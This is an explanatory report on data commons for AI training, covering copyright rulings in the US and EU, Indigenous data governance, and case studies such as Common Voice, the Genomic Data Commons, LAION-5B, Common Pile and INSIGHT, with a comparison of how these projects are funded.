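Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of the work the user copied and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it has a different purpose from the original. If training on the data is fair use, the developer doesn't need a copyright licence and can ignore the licence's conditions.

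The rulings so far depend heavily on the facts of each case. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Days after Alsup's ruling, another judge found for Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had not shown that its training harmed the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both judges ruled only on the evidence before them. It also cites the US Copyright Office's view that some training uses may be fair and others not.

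The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, the database owned by Thomson Reuters. It trained the tool partly on questions that its contractors had based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. The Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

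*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. ROSS argued that its use was transformative because it never showed the headnotes to its users. The court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS could have written its questions from about 10 million freely available court opinions, but chose the headnotes because they were easier to work with.

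The ruling does not directly settle cases about language models, because ROSS's tool only retrieved passages and didn't write anything. Lawyers expect those cases to test its reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

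The reasoning could help some data commons. Most authors write books for people to read, so a developer can argue that training serves a different purpose. But volunteers who record sentences for a speech corpus often do so to help train speech software. A company that copies the recordings for that purpose would have a harder time arguing that its use is transformative, particularly if the commons sells licences to developers. No appeals court has yet decided such a case.

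How a developer gets the data can also matter. Brinsa notes that ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. The court said this counted against ROSS, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. A login with clear terms therefore gives a commons a contract and some evidence to use in court. The contract may still fail if its terms amount to a private version of copyright. In 2024, Judge Alsup dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that scraped public posts, partly because the claims conflicted with federal copyright law.

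### Text and data mining in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access. A contract can't take this right away. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access mine works for any purpose, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

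Suppose the library posts its recordings online under CC BY-NC. The German university can train on them for research regardless of the licence or the website's terms. A European company can also train on them, even for a commercial product, unless the library has reserved its rights. The NC condition may not be enough to reserve them, since Creative Commons holds that its licences are not themselves reservations under Article 4. The library would need to add a separate notice that crawlers can read.

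The wording and format of that notice matter. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset of image links and captions. The website that hosted the picture had a ban on automated downloading, written in ordinary English. An appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION in December 2025, finding, among other things, that the ban was not machine-readable when LAION made its copy in 2021.

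The exceptions don't cover everything a developer might do. The Munich court found that they did not protect OpenAI when its models had memorised lyrics. Privacy law also still applies, so a company needs a legal basis to process recordings from which it can identify a speaker. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting rights reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. The summary may not name a corpus as small as 300 hours.

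Both exceptions require lawful access, so a commons has more control if it decides who can use its data. The library can admit users one by one, or let them work only on its own computers, instead of posting its recordings where anyone can download them. But keeping the recordings off the open web also keeps them from people who would have followed the licence anyway, such as a teacher who wants ten minutes of audio for a class.

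### Preference signals and the Sharing Shift

Creative Commons has tried to give data holders a way to express their wishes where a licence can't control training. In June 2025, it proposed CC signals, a set of standard statements that a holder could attach to a collection. Every signal includes a request that AI developers give credit. A holder could also ask them to contribute to the holder, contribute to the wider commons, or make the resulting AI system open.

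A signal works more as a norm than as a technical barrier. A developer might follow it to protect its reputation, or because it wants the data holder to keep publishing. But many developers have ignored simpler requests. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report that 30% of all web scrapes violated instructions in robots.txt files, and they note that several newer signals have had little uptake. CC signals could still help developers who want to behave well but don't know what a community expects. In Europe, a machine-readable signal might also carry legal weight if it clearly reserves the right to mine the data.

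In a March 2026 post about the AI summit in Delhi, Creative Commons said that communities often face a false choice between opening their data, which risks exploitation, and closing it, which leaves them with no influence on AI systems that affect them. It now calls for both legal tools and shared systems for governing access.

The Open Knowledge Foundation, which has long promoted open data, has a similar project called The Sharing Shift with researchers at CNRS, the French national research centre. The project develops and tests licences, governance models, standards and code, and aims to combine them with lawsuits. Its goal is for people who share data to have "enforceable boundaries" across platforms and countries. One of its founding papers, by Yaniv Benhamou and Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay, combines open licences with a data trust. The trust could monitor use and act for all the volunteers,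 few of whom could afford to sue a large company alone to enforce a licence.

But lawsuits can only enforce rights that people already have. Where training is fair use or falls under an EU exception, even a well-funded trust would lose its copyright claim. The project has so far published mainly papers and guides, so it is not yet clear whether its approach gives contributors more power.

### When the data concerns a group

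Most privacy law relies on individual rights, including the right to consent. But data from a few people can affect many others. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 speakers of a minority dialect let a company use their recordings, and the company builds software that recognises the dialect. A government could use the software to identify members of that minority from phone calls. The other 4,700 speakers would be as exposed as the 300, and none of them could prevent it by withholding consent.

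In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers, believing it was for research on diabetes, which was common in the tribe. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The consent forms had described the research broadly. But the findings about the tribe's origins contradicted its own account of where its people came from, so they also affected members who had given no blood. In 2010, the university agreed to pay 41 members a total of $700,000 and return the samples.

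Indigenous peoples have developed the fullest answer to this problem. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for Indigenous data:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the data.
- **Authority to control:** They should have authority over how others govern and use it.
- **Responsibility:** People who work with the data should show how they use it to support Indigenous peoples.
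- **Ethics:** The rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples should be the main concern throughout the data's life.

CARE complements the FAIR principles, which say that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can be fully FAIR and still violate CARE. If a museum puts recordings of a community's sacred songs online under CC0, they are easy to find and reuse, but the community can no longer decide who hears them. The museum can't undo this, because people may already have copies and CC0 is irrevocable. FAIR doesn't require data to be fully open, so the museum could publish a description of the recordings and let the community decide on requests to hear them.

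Partial openness can also undermine control. Scientists who sequenced the genome of a moa, an extinct bird from New Zealand, put the data in a repository that controls access to uphold Māori governance. But they had also put the sequence in GenBank, a public database, so anyone the repository turned away could get it there.

Copyright is often a poor tool for protecting a community's heritage, because somebody else owns the rights to material about the community. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* describes how a project to write licences for traditional knowledge ran into this problem with many communities. Kukutai describes the labels that communities can use instead. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have attached such labels to 1890 wax cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress, with conditions for access and use. The labels have no legal force, but researchers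 can learn from them what the community wants.

CARE includes collective benefit as well as control. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, tribes used the Māori data platform Te Whata to see vaccination rates among Māori by neighbourhood, which helped them decide where to send outreach teams. They needed more access to government data for this, so Indigenous data sovereignty doesn't always mean sharing less.

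Group consent requires someone to speak for the group, and members may disagree with the decision. Most Māori record at least one tribal affiliation in the census, so New Zealand already has bodies that can make such decisions, even though its privacy law recognises no collective rights. A city's bus passengers have no such body. Group consent doesn't replace individual consent for uses such as voice cloning.

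### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for AI datasets that launched in November 2025, lets data creators set their own terms. It grew partly out of Common Voice, Mozilla's project to collect speech recordings from volunteers. *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (Gillin, 2026) reports that some of the communities behind those recordings began to ask who benefited when AI companies used them. Some still wanted fully open licences, while others wanted more control, more transparency or payment.

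Contributors can share a dataset openly, require credit, allow only education or research, limit use to certain places, or charge for it. The Dholuo speech collection is on the platform under NOODL. Offering a choice of terms fits CARE better than a single open licence would, because a community can choose terms that suit its own data. But the platform can't ensure that the community makes the choice together. A university could upload recordings on terms that the speakers never discussed, unless the speakers have already agreed on how to decide, as the Dholuo contributors did in their workshops.

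The variety of terms also makes datasets harder to combine. Suppose a developer wants to train one speech model on 30 languages, using one dataset per language. Twenty of the datasets permit any use, six require a payment, three allow only research, and one forbids use outside Africa. To sell the model worldwide under these terms, the developer has to pay for six datasets and either negotiate over the last four or leave them out. If it leaves them out, the speakers of those four languages keep control of their recordings, but the model might not understand their speech.

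## What have existing data commons delivered?

The evidence on what data commons have delivered comes mostly from individual projects. It is good on access to the data, uneven on how much the data is used, and very thin on whether the public benefits.

### The GovLab's survey

The GovLab's *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025) provides the broadest count, analysing 60 data commons that the centre documented over six months. The largest group, at 34%, focuses on culture, language and knowledge. Only 13 of the 60 were created specifically to advance AI. Some of the others date from the 2000s, and their organisers later adapted them for AI. Almost 40% aim to support AI development worldwide, and 21 cover countries in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

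The GovLab's researchers searched in English and warn that they have probably missed projects from countries where most initiatives use other languages. They also ask readers to suggest additions by email, which favours projects known to people who read the GovLab's blog. The percentages therefore describe the GovLab's collection and could be quite different for data commons worldwide.

The survey counts each initiative once, whatever it has delivered. The additions that the GovLab announced in August 2025 include both Institutional Books, a collection of nearly a million public domain books that Harvard's law library has already published, and the Public Interest Corpus, whose organisers were still discussing its business model. They also include FineWeb 2, a useful filtered collection of web pages from Common Crawl. It fits the GovLab's own definition of a "collectively governed" pool poorly,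 because the people who wrote those pages have no part in running it.

In *Reimagining Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zahuranec, Singh and colleagues (2025) review the GovLab's work for that year but don't give a newer total. They report that hundreds of applicants competed for two grants of $100,000, which went to the Amazon Rainforest Evolution Index and the Malawi Voice Data Commons. In July 2026, the GovLab invited applications to an incubator for Indigenous languages and cultures. All of these efforts are too new to judge yet.

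Several older or larger projects offer more to judge. They differ widely, but the same questions apply to each: who got access to the data, who makes the decisions, what people built, and who benefited.

### Common Voice

Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings. More than a million people have contributed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*. In December 2025, the collection held 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, of which volunteers had checked and approved 25,886 hours, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). Version 26.0 later added 598 hours, according to its *Release live* announcement, in which Mozilla Common Voice appealed for help with checking because about a quarter of the read speech still needed it.

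Anyone can download the recordings for free under CC0. Access has become slightly less open since October 2025, when the Mozilla Foundation began offering the datasets only through Mozilla Data Collective, where users must create an account and accept terms of service. The English datasheet, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), forbids users to identify speakers or re-share the dataset. CC0 alone would allow re-sharing, so that ban presumably depends on the contract users accept when they download.

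Mozilla Data Collective has become a separate British company. When the Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced this in May, the platform had more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations. It was also introducing a feature that lets uploaders approve each download request. Common Voice keeps its open terms, so speakers who want to approve users would need to publish a separate dataset.

Volunteers and Mozilla share the decisions about Common Voice. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Common Voice*, a case study supported by Mozilla, describes how this worked in about 2021. A community that wanted to add its language had to translate 85% of the website and supply 5,000 sentences. Two other volunteers then checked whether each recording matched its sentence. Mozilla's team designed the platform, handled privacy, and took feedback through online forums. Speakers thus had a good deal of control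 over what the collection contained, but the study describes no vote on the terms of its release.

Adding a language also takes a lot of work. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) reports on teams from three Kenyan language communities who found only two suitable platforms for recording speech. It calls the entry to Common Voice a "rather steep on-ramp", partly because the teams had to find words for things like "database" and "speech recognition" before anybody could record a sentence.

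*Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and Rehman, 2026) reports that the organisers had translated the website into Pashto by early 2023, but a year later the collection had only 2.1 hours of speech from nine people, in a language with more than 60 million speakers. Then Voice of America's Pashto service covered the project, and three months later the collection had 75.9 hours from 971 people. Nothing on the platform had changed in that period, so the broadcasts are the most likely explanation for the growth.

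*From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that the Pashto collection then grew much faster, from 147 hours in September 2025 to 2,768.7 hours in December. That increase was about 87% of the read speech Common Voice added across all languages that quarter. Checking did not keep up, and only 975.89 of the Pashto hours were approved. Rapid growth in one language can make the whole commons appear to be growing quickly when most of its other languages are not.

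Hours also say little about how many voices a model can learn from. Jahani and colleagues calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for the approved Pashto clips. This is a measure of inequality that would be 0 if everyone had contributed equally and is close to 1 if a few people contributed nearly everything. *Neyshekar* (2026), which presents a separate collection of Persian speech, uses a more intuitive measure, the number of effective contributors:

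N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

Here p₁ is the first contributor's share of the hours, p₂ is the second's, and so on. Three people who each recorded a third count as three effective contributors. If one recorded 80% and the others 10% each, they count as 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 1.5. Persian Common Voice has 4,338 contributors but only about 70 effective ones. Half the hours came from 27 people, and nearly 64% of contributors recorded less than a minute each.

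The volunteers' recordings have produced working software. Rahman and Rehman trained Whisper Base, a small speech recognition model from OpenAI, on about 4,700 Pashto clips, using an ordinary laptop. They measured its word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words that the model gets wrong, leaves out and wrongly inserts, and N is the number of words the speaker said. The rate fell to 13.4%, compared with a published figure of 99.0% for the original model, but the two figures come from different tests, and other researchers had measured the original at 47.3% on natural speech. The training log is better evidence because it compares results on the same test recordings. The rate on those was 93.5% after 100 training steps and 13.4% after 4,900. That is a large improvement, although the recordings are of people reading short sentences, who are easier to understand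 than people chatting.

The benefits of data commons are harder to show, even in Rwanda, probably the best-known success. The start-up Digital Umuganda recruited volunteers to record Kinyarwanda, and a Mozilla fellow used the recordings to train what the Mozilla Foundation calls the first speech recognition engine for the language. Men and women contributed almost equally, and the foundation reports no problem recognising women's voices. The team released the model as open source.

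Digital Umuganda also developed Mbaza, a chatbot that gave Rwandans information about COVID-19. The European Commission reported 580,000 users by the end of 2021, and Digital Umuganda's *Challenges & opportunities in building & accessing AI services in Rwanda* later put the total at 2.2 million users and 14 million questions. These figures show that many Rwandans wanted health information in their own language, but not that the donated speech recordings helped to provide it. BMZ's *Mbaza COVID-19 Chatbot*, a page from Germany's development ministry, confirms that people used the chatbot through simple phone messages. The Commission described voice as a feature of the next version, and Digital Umuganda's total doesn't separate voice from text.

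### The Genomic Data Commons

The US National Cancer Institute's Genomic Data Commons collects data from research projects, and its main problem is making their results comparable. Two laboratories can sequence identical tumours and get slightly different results, called batch effects, because they use different machines, chemicals or software. If one laboratory handled most of the aggressive tumours, a model might learn to recognise that laboratory instead of the disease.

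The commons processes every project's data in the same way, which removes differences caused by software but not differences in how the laboratories prepared their samples. *Data Lakes, Clouds, and Commons* (Grossman, 2019) lists the steps in building a commons: organisers agree on governance, design a data model, set up the platform, help researchers submit data, then clean the data, process it and finally open it to outsiders.

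Much of this is slow manual work. Grossman describes a less laborious alternative, the data lake, which stores each file with an identifier and a short description and leaves the rest to whoever uses the file. This saves effort on files that nobody opens, but the people who understood a file may have moved on by the time somebody opens it.

Commons also need to connect many sources of data to many analysis tools, and both keep changing. Grossman (2018), in *A Proposed End-To-End Principle for Data Commons*, recommends a "narrow middle", in which everything connects through four core services:

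- An identifier service gives each file a permanent ID and finds where the file is stored.
- A metadata service returns a basic description of the file.
- An access service checks who the user is and which datasets that person may open.
- A data model service defines how patients, samples and test results relate to each other, checks new submissions against that model, and answers searches.

The idea comes from the internet, whose central network only moves data, while the computers at either end do the more complex work. This is why video streaming could spread without anyone redesigning the routers. Connecting each of 10 data sources directly to each of 20 tools would take 200 connections, but connecting them all to a shared middle would take 30.

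Suppose a researcher wants to study men over 50 who smoked and whose tumours have a mutation in KRAS, a gene often involved in cancer. The data model service finds the patients and the IDs of their files. The access service checks that the researcher may open those files, and the identifier service locates them. The researcher's software can then fetch the files without specifying which project collected them.

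The Genomic Data Commons provides some evidence that the design works. Its builders didn't plan for Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, because few researchers used them when the system was being built between 2014 and 2016. When notebooks became popular, they worked with the commons without any changes.

Grossman advises communities to agree quickly on identifiers, metadata and access, but to wait before standardising data models, since a premature standard can hold back better ideas or be ignored. This approach to interoperability is more cautious than the shared taxonomy Gasser wanted in Geneva. Its drawback is that two commons that can exchange files may still record the same diagnosis differently.

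The National Cancer Institute runs the commons and built it with the University of Chicago and the Ontario Institute for Cancer Research. Much of the data is open to everyone, but researchers need official approval to see inherited DNA and other records that might identify a patient. Patients had a say mainly by deciding to consent to the original studies. The commons easily meets Grossman's definition of a data commons, but van Maanen and colleagues would see at most a thin community in it.

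By 2026, the Genomic Data Commons held more than 10 petabytes from 91 project datasets, according to the National Cancer Institute's *The Genomic Data Commons at the Ten-Year Mark* (2026). It had 233,000 unique visitors that March. Staudt's *NCI Genomic Data Commons* reports about 73,000 a month for January 2021, but that figure counts internet addresses, so someone who connected from home and from work would be counted twice, while a whole laboratory behind one address might be counted once.

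Visitor counts also differ from user counts. The National Cancer Institute's *Connecting Data to Accelerate Cancer Research* reports more than 100,000 unique users a year for the entire Cancer Research Data Commons, which includes the Genomic Data Commons. The Genomic Data Commons can't have 233,000 users in a month if the whole has around 100,000 in a year, so the two pages must be counting different things. Many of the visitors probably looked around without analysing any data.

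Researchers have built AI models with the data. In 2018, Nicolas Coudray and colleagues at New York University downloaded 1,634 microscope slide images of lung tissue from the commons and trained a model to tell apart healthy tissue and the two most common types of lung cancer. Its average area under the curve (AUC) was about 0.97. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model also did fairly well on slides from the researchers' own hospital.

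The National Cancer Institute argues that consistent processing helps AI models find real biological signals. This is reasonable for gene sequences, but hospitals prepare and stain their own microscope slides. In 2021, Frederick Howard and colleagues showed that models could identify which hospital had submitted a slide from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the project that supplied Coudray's slides. Since hospitals differ in their patients and survival rates, a model can score well by identifying the hospital. Tests inside the commons may therefore overstate a model's accuracy.

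As evidence of the commons' wider influence, the National Cancer Institute cites thousands of references to it in publications, and more than 11,000 citations of one 2012 paper on breast cancer. But that paper appeared four years before the commons opened, so the commons can't account for all of those citations. A better sign of demand is a childhood cancer dataset released in October 2025, which became the second most accessed on the platform within a few months. The institute calls the commons' overall effect on cancer research "immeasurable", which may be meant as praise, but the inability to measure that effect is also a problem.

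### Medical images after the pandemic

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a similar commons for scans. Associations of radiologists and physicists set it up with the University of Chicago in 2020 to help developers build AI tools for COVID-19. It had released more than 100,000 imaging studies by December 2022, according to the Radiological Society of North America (2022). According to MIDRC's later entry in a HeroX contest, it had released over 145,000 studies to researchers, about half of the more than 300,000 that hospitals had supplied.

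Some of the difference is deliberate. MIDRC keeps part of the incoming data in a separate, private commons so that it can test finished models on scans their developers have never seen. Open downloads can't offer this useful service, because a developer who has every scan can train on the test scans, by accident or on purpose.

Anyone who registers and accepts a data use agreement can use the public part of MIDRC's collection. By May 2024, MIDRC had built an index for searching its own collection and the National Cancer Institute's Imaging Data Commons together, covering more than 732,000 image series (MIDRC, 2024). Another MIDRC tool compares the patients in a dataset with the US population, so developers can see who is missing before training begins.

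MIDRC's infrastructure has evidently outlived the COVID-19 emergency it was meant for. MIDRC is now turning to cancer and other chronic diseases, and it describes plans for collections on diabetes, liver disease and heart disease. The totals that RSNA and MIDRC publish are counts of scans, which don't show whether any COVID-19 patient received better care because of the infrastructure.

### LAION-5B

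LAION, the German non-profit in the Hamburg copyright case, took images from the open web without asking permission. Its LAION-5B dataset, released in March 2022, is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images, each paired with the text that accompanied the image online. LAION found the links in Common Crawl's archive and discarded poor matches using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Anyone could download the list and fetch the images from the original websites without approval. This is open access in Ostrom's sense, although many people would call it a commons.

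Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators, was trained on parts of LAION-5B. Researchers also used it to train open versions of OpenAI's CLIP. One of them correctly identified 78.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, without having trained on that test's examples, compared with about 76% for OpenAI's best published version. OpenAI had not released its training images, so the open versions gave outsiders their first chance to study how such a model depends on its data.

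LAION decided what to include, using automatic filters. The people who took the photographs, or who appeared in them, could only ask for removal later. LAION advised against using the dataset for finished commercial products, but access was open, so the advice was not binding.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He started with the images that LAION's own software had marked as probably unsafe and compared their digital fingerprints with those of known illegal images, so he could search without looking at the pictures. He identified 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because the method mainly finds images already known to be illegal and some links had stopped working.

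LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. LAION had removed 2,236 entries, roughly one in 2.6 million, using lists of links and fingerprints from child protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. But possessing even one such image is a crime in many countries, and a copy of the full image collection would have contained hundreds or thousands.

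LAION took about eight months to repair the dataset, and during that time researchers who followed the rules lost access to the official version. Those who already had copies could keep using them, including the illegal links. LAION asked them to switch to the new version but could not force them to, and it could not remove what existing models had learned. In 2024, Human Rights Watch checked a very small sample of the dataset and found links to identifiable photographs of Brazilian and Australian children. Families had posted some of these photographs for only a few relatives or friends to see.

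LAION-5B is a severe case of the pollution that Hess and Ostrom warned about. The dataset's openness helped, because an outsider like Thiel could inspect it. Private companies scraped much of the same web, and nobody outside those companies can check what they collected. But LAION could have run the same fingerprint checks with the same organisations before releasing the data, instead of relying on others to find the worst of it afterwards.

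LAION-5B clearly benefited researchers, the companies that built image generators and people who enjoy using them. Illustrators whose work the dataset linked to, and who now compete with those generators, may reasonably feel that it harmed them.

### The Common Pile and Common Corpus

After several years of lawsuits over scraped text, some developers tested how good a language model could be if trained only on text that anyone may use. The GovLab lists one such effort, the Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025. It succeeded the Pile, an earlier EleutherAI collection that included much unlicensed text.

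The Common Pile contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. The organisers accepted only text that was in the public domain or under a licence that permits any use, so they excluded material under non-commercial terms. They also left out some large collections whose licence labels they didn't trust, because people sometimes upload another person's work under an open licence without the right to do so. The organisers call this licence laundering.

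To test the collection, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power on text selected with far fewer restrictions. The Comma models were relatively strong on academic knowledge and programming. They were weaker on common sense, such as predicting what a person in a described scene will do next, perhaps because research papers and legal documents rarely describe everyday activities.

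This sound comparison shows that a developer can match a respectable 2023 model without using unlicensed text, but not that it can match the best models. The team also included Qwen3, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, which performed far better. There may not be enough openly licensed text to close that gap, since even the 2-trillion-token run had to repeat some sources many times.

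Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, is roughly as ambitious, with about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. Much of it consists of old newspapers and books that libraries have digitised. Software that converts scanned pages to text makes mistakes, so PleIAs had to develop tools to correct them. The company used the collection to train its own models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters.

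Anyone can download either corpus immediately. The organisers decide what goes in, and most of the writers have no say, because they died long ago or agreed to any use when they chose an open licence. A public university or a cautious company gains text that is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. So far, the benefit has gone to developers. The reports on Comma give test scores, and nobody has yet shown that a service built on these models has left a group of its users better off.

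### INSIGHT

INSIGHT, a British collection of eye scans, is the most tightly controlled of these projects. The Open Data Policy Lab's *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons* reports that it holds 35 million images, which researchers can combine with anonymised patient records. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London leads INSIGHT with University Hospitals Birmingham. Researchers apply for access, work with the data in a secure environment, and pay a price based on their intended use, including its potential commercial value.

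The hospitals remain responsible for the records and decide who may use them. A board that includes patients and members of the public advises the hospitals on whether a proposed use is in the public interest. This gives patients a more regular role than they have in the Genomic Data Commons, and a much larger one than people pictured in LAION-5B have. But the board only advises, and patients can't elect or dismiss the people who make the decision.

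The best-known AI model connected with the collection is RETFound, which researchers at Moorfields and University College London described in *Nature* in 2023. They trained it on about 1.6 million unlabelled eye images, less than 5% of INSIGHT's current total. The model first learned to fill in hidden parts of an image, a task that needs no labels from doctors, so other researchers can adapt it to a particular disease with relatively few labelled scans.

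RETFound outperformed the older models it was compared with on most tasks. Its AUC was about 0.94 on one set of images of diabetic eye disease, but only about 0.67 for predicting Parkinson's disease from eye images, which is too low for diagnosing individual patients. The team released the trained model for non-commercial use, so researchers in other countries can benefit from the training images without seeing them. This partly makes up for the limits on access to the images.

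RETFound's developers worked at the hospital that holds the images or with its long-standing partners, so their success shows that the data is valuable but not how well the application process serves outsiders. The *Nature* paper directs people who want the training images to INSIGHT and promises an answer to enquiries within two weeks, though that answer may just be an application form. Judging access would require knowing how many applications INSIGHT receives and approves, how long approval takes and what applicants pay. The Open Data Policy Lab's comparison, which by its own account relied on what the projects' websites made public, gives none of these figures.

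Patients could eventually benefit a great deal, since eye scans are quick and cheap and may reveal disease elsewhere in the body. The *Nature* results are an early step, because they come from stored images of patients whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Someone still has to turn a research model into a product, test it in ordinary clinics, and show that patients who have the test do better than those who don't.

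### Access, use and public benefit

Put side by side, the projects have much more to say about who can get the data than about what good it has done.

| Project | Who got access | Who decides | What people built | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Anyone with an account | Mozilla sets the terms; volunteers choose and check content | Speech recognition for Pashto, Kinyarwanda and other languages | Developers; effect on speakers not measured |
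| Genomic Data Commons | Anyone for open data; approved researchers for the rest | A government agency | Cancer models and a large body of research | Researchers; effect on patients not separated from other causes |
| LAION-5B | Anyone | A small non-profit | Stable Diffusion and open versions of CLIP | AI companies, researchers and users, at some cost to people in the data |
| Common Pile | Anyone | The research team | Two language models on a par with 2023 models | Developers who want to avoid unlicensed text |
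| INSIGHT | Approved, paying researchers | Hospitals, with advice from patients | RETFound, by researchers close to the hospital | Researchers; effect on patients not yet shown |

Access is the best-documented result because it is the easiest to count. Servers record downloads automatically, and organisations applying for grants have good reason to publish the totals. The figures are fairly convincing for Common Voice, which offers recordings in many languages that had almost none before. They are weakest for INSIGHT, where the size of the collection is public but the number of outsiders who gained access is not.

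Evidence of use consists mainly of research papers. The papers on Comma, the Pashto model and the lung cancer model each show that someone could build something specific from shared data, but not how often this happens. A list of success stories would look much the same for a project with three successful models whether it had a thousand downloads or a million. Use is especially hard to track for open projects because people can take the data and never report back. The Mozilla Foundation can name audio deepfake detectors as one use of Common Voice, but it has no way of knowing about most of the others.

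Public benefit has by far the least evidence. Measuring it would mean following the people who were supposed to gain, such as Kinyarwanda speakers who can't read or patients with early eye disease, and comparing them with similar people who had no access to the new tool. It would also mean considering what developers would have used if the commons hadn't existed. None of the sources on these projects describes such a study. INSIGHT is in the best position to organise one because it knows who its users are and could make reporting results a condition of access.

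## Who pays for a data commons, and who gains from it?

Almost everything a data commons does beyond storing files costs money, as would a study of whether INSIGHT helps patients. Governments, foundations and members pay most of these costs today. When the data is free to all, the companies with the most computing power, staff and customers can probably profit most from it, and they don't have to give anything back. Several proposals would return some of the value. They work best where someone controls something the companies need. The money they could raise from web data would usually do more good if spent on shared services than if paid to individuals.

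### What the money goes on

A data commons has to pay for collection, cleaning, hosting, legal work and administering its rules. For the library with 300 hours of recordings in a regional language, suppose an hour of anyone's work costs €25. If speakers need two hours to produce each usable hour of speech, and listeners need two more to check it, collection and cleaning each take 600 hours and cost €15,000. Lawyers might charge €10,000 for a contract with the company that wants to build a voice assistant. Handling 200 applications a year at three hours each costs €15,000, and an auditor who inspects the company's records might charge €5,000.

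| Cost | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Collection (volunteers' time) | €15,000 | None |
| Cleaning (volunteers' time) | €15,000 | None |
| Hosting | Under €10 | Under €10 |
| Legal work | €10,000 | None |
| Running the rules | €20,000 | €20,000 |

Storing 300 hours of speech, about 35 gigabytes, costs less than a euro a month at an assumed monthly price of €20 per terabyte. The total cost over ten years is about €240,000, of which €200,000 is spent on applying the rules. Open access is popular partly because it costs little to run. The library could avoid nearly all the cost of the rules by releasing everything under CC0, but it would lose control of the recordings.

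Hosting is a much bigger expense for genomic data. At the same rate, storing the Genomic Data Commons' 10 petabytes would cost about €2.4 million a year, not including analysis.

### Ten commons and their funders

The Open Data Policy Lab compares how ten data commons pay their bills.

| Project | What it shares | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| All of Us (US) | Health data | US government |
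| AIDA Data Hub (Sweden) | Data for medical research | Membership fees and paid services |
| India AI Platform | Links to non-personal datasets | Indian government |
| GainForest (Switzerland) | Biodiversity and environmental data | Donations and foundations |
| INSIGHT (UK) | Eye images | Government research grant, the health service, charges to researchers |
| MIDRC (US) | Medical images | US government, with a grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
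| MLCommons (US) | Datasets for training and testing AI | Membership fees, with waivers for academics, individuals and small start-ups |
| Common Voice (international) | Speech recordings | Grants and donations; partners include Nvidia and the Gates Foundation |
| OpenStreetMap (international) | Map data | Donations, membership fees and a yearly conference |
| POSMO (Switzerland) | Records of how people travel | A foundation's seed grant, shares that members buy, and project work |

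The Lab sorts nine of the ten data commons into three groups, led by governments, philanthropy or members, and leaves INSIGHT ungrouped. AIDA is in the government group even though its listed income comes from members. The Lab chose the ten to show a range of funding models, so they don't show which model is most common. It also says it does not judge whether the models are effective or will last.

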